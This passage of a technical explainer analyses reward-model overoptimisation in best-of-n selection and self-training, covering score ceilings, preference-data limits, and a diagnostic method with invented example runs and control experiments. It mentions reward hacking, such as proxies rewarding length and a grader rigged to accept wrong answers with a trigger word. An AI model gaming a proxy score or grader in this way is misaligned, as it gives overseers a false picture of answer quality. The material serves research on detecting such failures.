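The standard deviation of the true reward on the 320 test questions also fell from about 0.94 to 0.33 as the model stopped giving final answers.

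Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell early in the 476-step run, from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45. That decline amounts to only 14 questions, and the run used a single random seed. The much larger collapse on the 320 questions is not in doubt, but this run is weak evidence about exactly when it began.

### Score ceilings

A score at the top of its scale can flatten a curve while the answers keep improving. Suppose that the quality of the base policy's answers has a spread of 1, and that the gold judge can't give any answer more than 1 point above the base policy's average. Now let the true average quality rise by 1, 2 and 3 points, with a proxy that measures it perfectly and has no upper limit:

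| True gain | Measured gold gain | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.93 |

The gold score barely moves between the second and third rows, while the gap nearly doubles. The proxy is right here and the gold judge is wrong, although the pattern looks like judge decoupling. Exact-match scores have a similar limit. If 95% of answers are already correct, selection can't raise accuracy by more than 5 points, although the explanations may still improve.

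If the proxy reaches its ceiling first, increasing n barely helps. Suppose 60% of a model's answers meet every criterion in a rubric. The best of 4 answers then has a perfect score 97% of the time, so a larger n can add almost nothing. Perfect-scoring answers are tied, and selection picks among them at random. Both scores level off and the gap stops growing, as with coverage loss, but the answers may still differ a lot in quality. A stricter rubric could find the better ones.

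Limits on answer length can have similar effects. Sahoo and Shenk allowed at most 256 tokens, or pieces of words, per answer. Their proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. The average answer grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half, which left little room to grow further or to include the final answer the prompt asked for. They could not determine whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space.

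Another score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was designed to detect answers that only sounded like a lawyer's. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training and stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so training raised it close to its maximum too.

### Too little preference data

A reward model can also run out of information. Aouad and colleagues ask how much gold score a given number of human comparisons can support, however cleverly a developer uses them. In their model, there is a large universe of possible answers, and their gold scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these answers is suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K from the base policy, they prove that

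G ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K limits how far selection can move. It gives 1.41σ√K, slightly above the 1.3σ√K that best-of-n gains when it selects on the gold score itself. The part with M reflects the limited information in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the current prompt. In this model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so selection can at most find the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal scores grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

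With p = 0.01, the limits from the data are:

| Comparisons | Highest possible G | n at which K reaches the data limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26σ | about 550 |
| 100,000 | 3.90σ | about 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45σ | about 54,000 |

Ten times as much data allows n to be about ten times as large, but raises the limit on the gold score by less than 20%. Beyond the n in the last column, extra candidates can't raise the limit, although the proxy score keeps rising and the gap widens. We can't tell from the data limit whether the gold score will then level off or fall. The values of n are only rough estimates, because p is hard to measure and real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for this generalisation.

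They tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold score. Its labels on up to 300,000 comparisons were used to train proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy and number of comparisons, M, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold gain. The square root of log M explained 97–99% of the variation in this peak when the labels had no noise. A linear fit in M explained only about half, which shows that extra data has diminishing benefits.

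The exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well (99.0% compared with 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

The experiment also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts might help less. The fits use only the highest gold gain for each proxy, so they show how the height of the peak depends on the data, but not whether the gold score stayed at its peak as n increased.

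A proxy can lose its ability to distinguish the very best answers because of limited data or because it has independent Laplace errors, as in the earlier example where the share of right answers levelled off at 73%. In both cases, the proxy still separates good answers from bad ones over most of its range, so its correlation with the gold score on ordinary answers can be high even when increasing n no longer improves the result.

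## Telling the explanations apart

When the gap widens while the gold score stays flat or falls, the cause can be overoptimisation, coverage loss, judge decoupling or a score ceiling. Each needs a different response. Five measurements are usually enough to tell them apart, and four control runs help with the remaining cases.

Three invented runs illustrate the method. In each, a developer repeatedly keeps the best of 4 answers to every prompt and tunes the model on the answers kept. The scores show how much the model's ordinary answers improve on the base policy's, measured in standard deviations of each score among the base policy's answers to the same prompt.

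| Round | A: proxy | A: gold | A: gap | B: proxy | B: gold | B: gap | C: proxy | C: gold | C: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

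Run A is a case of overoptimisation, run B of coverage loss and run C of judge decoupling. The gap distinguishes run B by round 3 but barely separates A from C, whose gaps never differ by more than 0.2. After round 3, run C has the wider gap of the two, although only run A's answers have started to get worse.

### Five measurements, cheapest first

After round 4, the developer takes some further measurements, which are also invented:

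| Measurement | Base policy | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in gold score since round 2 | – | −0.40 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Gap left after calibration | 0 | 1.16 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Proxy spread | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Gold spread | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Gold gain if the proxy picks the best of 4 | 0.62 | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |
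| Gold gain if the gold score picks the best of 4 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The last two rows follow from the gain formula, with i(4) = 1.03.

1. Find the direction of the gold score. Subtract the earlier round's gold score from the later round's on each prompt, and compute a 95% interval for the average difference. If the whole interval is below zero, as it should be for run A with enough prompts, coverage loss or a ceiling can't be the full explanation. An interval that includes zero supports a plateau only if it is narrow. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, couldn't establish whether self-training made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, so they claimed only that any change was smaller than about 11 percentage points. The interval also has to be wider if the developer picked the earlier round for its high gold score, as in the test that Gui and colleagues use for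 declines.

2. Calibrate the proxy on the base policy and recompute the gap. In these runs, one point of proxy score predicts 0.6 points of gold score. For run B, the forecast after round 4 is 0.78 and the measured gain is 0.80, so ordinary noise in the proxy explains the entire gap. For runs A and C, the forecast is 1.56, far above the measured 0.40 and 0.60. This rules out noise as the only cause, provided that the calibration is accurate at such high proxy scores, but it doesn't separate A from C.

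3. Compare the within-prompt correlation on the base policy's answers and on the current ones. A low value at the start means that the proxy never ranked answers well. Landesberg puts the point at which best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a correlation of about 0.4. All three runs start at 0.6. In run C, the correlation drops to 0.1 after one round and then to zero, so further selection achieves nothing. In run A, it drops to 0.4, −0.1 and then −0.4. The proxy now prefers the worse answers, and another round will probably lower the gold score again.

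4. Compare the spreads of both scores. In run B, both have almost vanished, which indicates coverage loss. If only the gold spread had vanished, the likely causes would be a ceiling on the gold score or answers that differ only in style. If only the proxy spread had vanished, the proxy would probably be at its ceiling. In runs A and C, both scores still vary, which rules out all of these.

5. Measure how much the gold score would gain if it did the selecting itself. In runs A and C, the best of 4 current answers is still 0.93 better than the average one, so good answers are available and the proxy is failing to find them. In run B, a perfect selector would gain only 0.05, so a better proxy can't help much.

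The third measurement has to use answers from the current model because a judge can become less accurate as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, cites a judge that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

For a judge that only accepts or rejects, a simple substitute for the correlation is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In Zhou's main experiment, this difference fell from 0.31 to 0.06 while accuracy stayed flat, much as in run C. Zhou calculated it across all questions, though, so it doesn't isolate the ranking of answers to the same question.

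When answers can be marked right or wrong, pass@k is another check for coverage loss. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), pass@k often falls for large k during reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. If pass@1 and pass@k have both levelled off and the spreads are still large, coverage loss is probably not the cause.

### Why noise inflates the gain from gold selection

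The fifth measurement is easy to get wrong. Using the same gold score both to pick the best answer and to measure its quality tends to overestimate that quality, because the highest score is partly luck. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the gold score in the role of the proxy.

Suppose the gold scores in run B come from human ratings whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.50, nearly all of it noise. Taking the highest-rated of 4 answers and reporting its rating gives an apparent gain of 1.03 × 0.50 = 0.52. The real gain is about 0.005.

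The noise also reduces the measured correlation from 0.6 to 0.06. The developer would see varied gold scores, almost no correlation and plenty of room for improvement, and would diagnose judge decoupling. The only sign of a different problem would be the tiny spread in proxy scores. A developer who missed it might spend months on a better proxy when the real problem is that the model's answers are nearly all the same.

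As with a noisy proxy, the remedy is to collect two independent gold scores for each answer, select by one and report the other. The covariance between the two scores also estimates the real variance in quality, without the noise.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026, *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*) showed how large the inflation can be. They trained five copies of a model that answers questions about images, changing only the random seed, and collected 16 answers from each copy to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if the model solved it at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best copy separately for each problem seemed to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points over the best single copy. When they chose copies using eight of each copy's answers to a problem and scored them on the other eight, the advantage fell to 2.0 percentage points.

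They also shuffled the 80 right-or-wrong results for each problem among the five copies, which removes any real difference between them. The shuffled data still showed an average advantage of 0.096. A small real advantage is still possible, because with 16 answers per copy, their test would detect a true advantage of about 0.05 only half the time.

*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from robotics. A simulated robot tried 16 candidate movements from the same position, and what happened after each movement was partly random. Picking the movement with the best outcome appeared to raise the success rate by 0.102. Picking it by its results on three attempts and scoring it on a fourth raised the rate by only 0.009. Adding candidates increased the first figure mostly through luck, although the increase looks like growing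 potential. The second figure stayed flat.

The separate-score estimate is slightly pessimistic, since selecting by noisy scores doesn't always find the best candidate. Gao, Cao and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower bound. For the upper bound, they average all the attempts for each candidate and use those averages both to select and to score. If the two bounds are far apart, the developer needs more gold measurements per answer.

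Exact match avoids this problem when it scores individual answers, because rechecking an answer gives the same result. If a model judge repeats its mistakes, selecting by one of its scores and reporting the other does not remove the bias.

### Four control runs

The measurements describe the current answers but don't always show what produced them. A control run can help by repeating part of the experiment with one thing changed.

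#### Random selection

The developer tunes the base policy on the same number of randomly chosen answers. Any change that also appears in this run comes from the tuning rather than from the proxy. If the gold score falls as much as in run A, the training settings may be damaging the model. *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* (2026) uses a similar control to separate the effect of training on a model's own outputs from that of training on approved ones.

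This control may not stay flat. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting experiments with random rewards in reinforcement learning. Some found large gains on a maths benchmark, possibly because the model had already seen the benchmark's problems, while others found no consistent gain and sometimes a decline. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the same model trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other. Tuning on randomly selected answers may behave differently, but the developer should measure the control for the model being tested rather than assume it stays at zero.

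A check that takes less work is to evaluate the base policy twice without any tuning. Xu and colleagues did this on 200 maths problems, with one answer to each, using the setting that is supposed to make answers repeatable. Between the two runs, the untuned model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine problems and gain it for six others. A change of that size after a round of tuning would therefore be very weak evidence that the tuning had affected what the model can solve.

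#### Selection by gold

Here the developer uses the gold score to pick the winning answers and keeps everything else the same. Starting from the round 4 models, a round of tuning on gold-selected answers should clearly improve runs A and C but hardly change run B. Zhou's exact-match control applied the same idea from the start of training. Once the developer has used a gold score to select training answers, it is no longer independent, so the developer needs a separate measure to judge the result.

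#### The same proxy on a fresh base-policy pool

This control uses the earlier comparison between a tuned model and best-of-n from the base policy at the same proxy gain. In runs A and C, that gain is 2.6, which best-of-n reaches at an n of about 130 if the scores are normally distributed. The calibration line predicts a gold gain of 1.56 at that proxy gain.

If the fresh pool gives only about 0.5, selection on the proxy is enough to explain most of run A's decline, and the straight calibration line was wrong for the highest-scoring answers. If it gives about 1.5, the proxy still works on the base policy's answers and fails only on those that tuning produced. The pool should be new because the old one may already have influenced the calibration or the choice of n.

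#### A second independent gold score

The developer rescores the stored answers from rounds 0, 2 and 4 with a different kind of gold measure. If both gold scores fall in run A, a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the drop. If the new score keeps rising in run C while the original stays flat, the original gold score has missed a real improvement. Agreement between two model judges is weaker evidence than agreement between a model judge and experts who have enough time, since model judges make many of the same mistakes.

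### How many prompts the diagnosis needs

With too few gold scores, runs A and C look the same. To detect a change of d between two rounds on the same prompts, the developer needs roughly

number of prompts = (2.8 × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. The 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. A pilot in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) found an effect of 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309. The formula gives 53 pairs, close to the 55 from the study's slightly more exact calculation.

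In runs A and C, the gold spread among current answers is 0.9. With one answer per prompt from each round, s is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, if tuning changes every prompt's average by the same amount.

| What the developer wants to detect | Size | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run A's fall from round 2 to round 4 | 0.4 | about 80 |
| The difference between A and C at round 4 | 0.2 | about 320 |
| Run A's fall from round 2 to round 3 | 0.1 | about 1,270 |

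With 50 prompts, the interval for any such change is about ±0.35. After round 3, run A's change since round 2 would be −0.10 ± 0.35 and run C's would be 0 ± 0.35. In about a third of such experiments, run C would appear to have fallen by more than run A. Even the much larger fall by round 4 would be statistically clear only about 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues saw a 10-point drop in refusals on 10 prompts, but it disappeared with 50.

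Sampling more answers per prompt helps up to a point. On a set of 164 programming problems, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging over repeated answers can reduce the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4% to 1–2%. But extra answers don't remove real differences between prompts. If the true change varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting run A's fall of 0.1 takes about 1,470 prompts with one answer each, about 510 with four, and at least about 200 however many answers are sampled.

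When gold scores are either right or wrong, s² is approximately the share of prompts on which the two rounds differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this to show that a small change can be easier to detect than a larger one if the two versions rarely disagree. Detecting a 3-point fall in accuracy takes about 870 prompts if the two rounds differ on 10% of them, and about 440 if they differ on 5%.

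The estimate of s may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, the calculated number of prompts will be a quarter of the number needed.

The within-prompt correlation can separate run A from run C with 120 gold scores, whereas detecting the fall of 0.1 in the average takes more than 2,500. Four current answers to each of 30 prompts give the correlation a standard error of about 0.1, which is enough to distinguish run A's −0.4 from run C's zero after round 3. The correlation indicates what further selection is likely to do, but it doesn't prove that the answers have already got worse.

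Results also vary between training runs. When Xu and colleagues repeated one self-training method with three random seeds, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, so the diagnosis of one run may not apply to the method as a whole.

### What to do about each diagnosis

For run A, the developer should go back to the model from round 2, where the gold score was highest, and check it on prompts that weren't used to choose it. If the gold score also fell in the fresh base-policy pool, a smaller n is the right choice for best-of-n, and the cross-fitted limit described earlier is a way to set it. If the gold score kept rising in that pool, tuning caused the damage, so stopping at an earlier round matters more than reducing n.

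Run B needs more varied sampling. Neither more rounds of the same procedure nor a better proxy would help much, because there is almost nothing to select from. The developer could return to round 1, when the spreads were still about 0.5, and keep several different good answers to each prompt instead of one.

There is some evidence that preserving variety helps. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), training a model to agree with its own majority answer lowered its best-of-32 accuracy from 0.603 to 0.526. Adding an exploration bonus raised the final accuracy to 0.569, recovering about half of the loss, and helped in five of six training runs.

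Making the samples more random may not be enough. On one of the robot tasks that Gao, Cao and colleagues studied, greater sampling variance created almost no real room for improvement (0.003), while deliberately shifting the movement in different directions created 0.158. For a language model, the equivalent might be asking for different methods instead of just raising the temperature. In either case, the developer should confirm with separate gold scores that the new answers differ in quality.

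Run C needs a better proxy. The new training comparisons should come from the current model's answers, which the old proxy can't rank. The developer should stop tuning until the new proxy has a clearly positive within-prompt correlation on those answers, because a plateau may not last. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a grader accept wrong answers that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was an opening "Certainly", but fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when it was "python".
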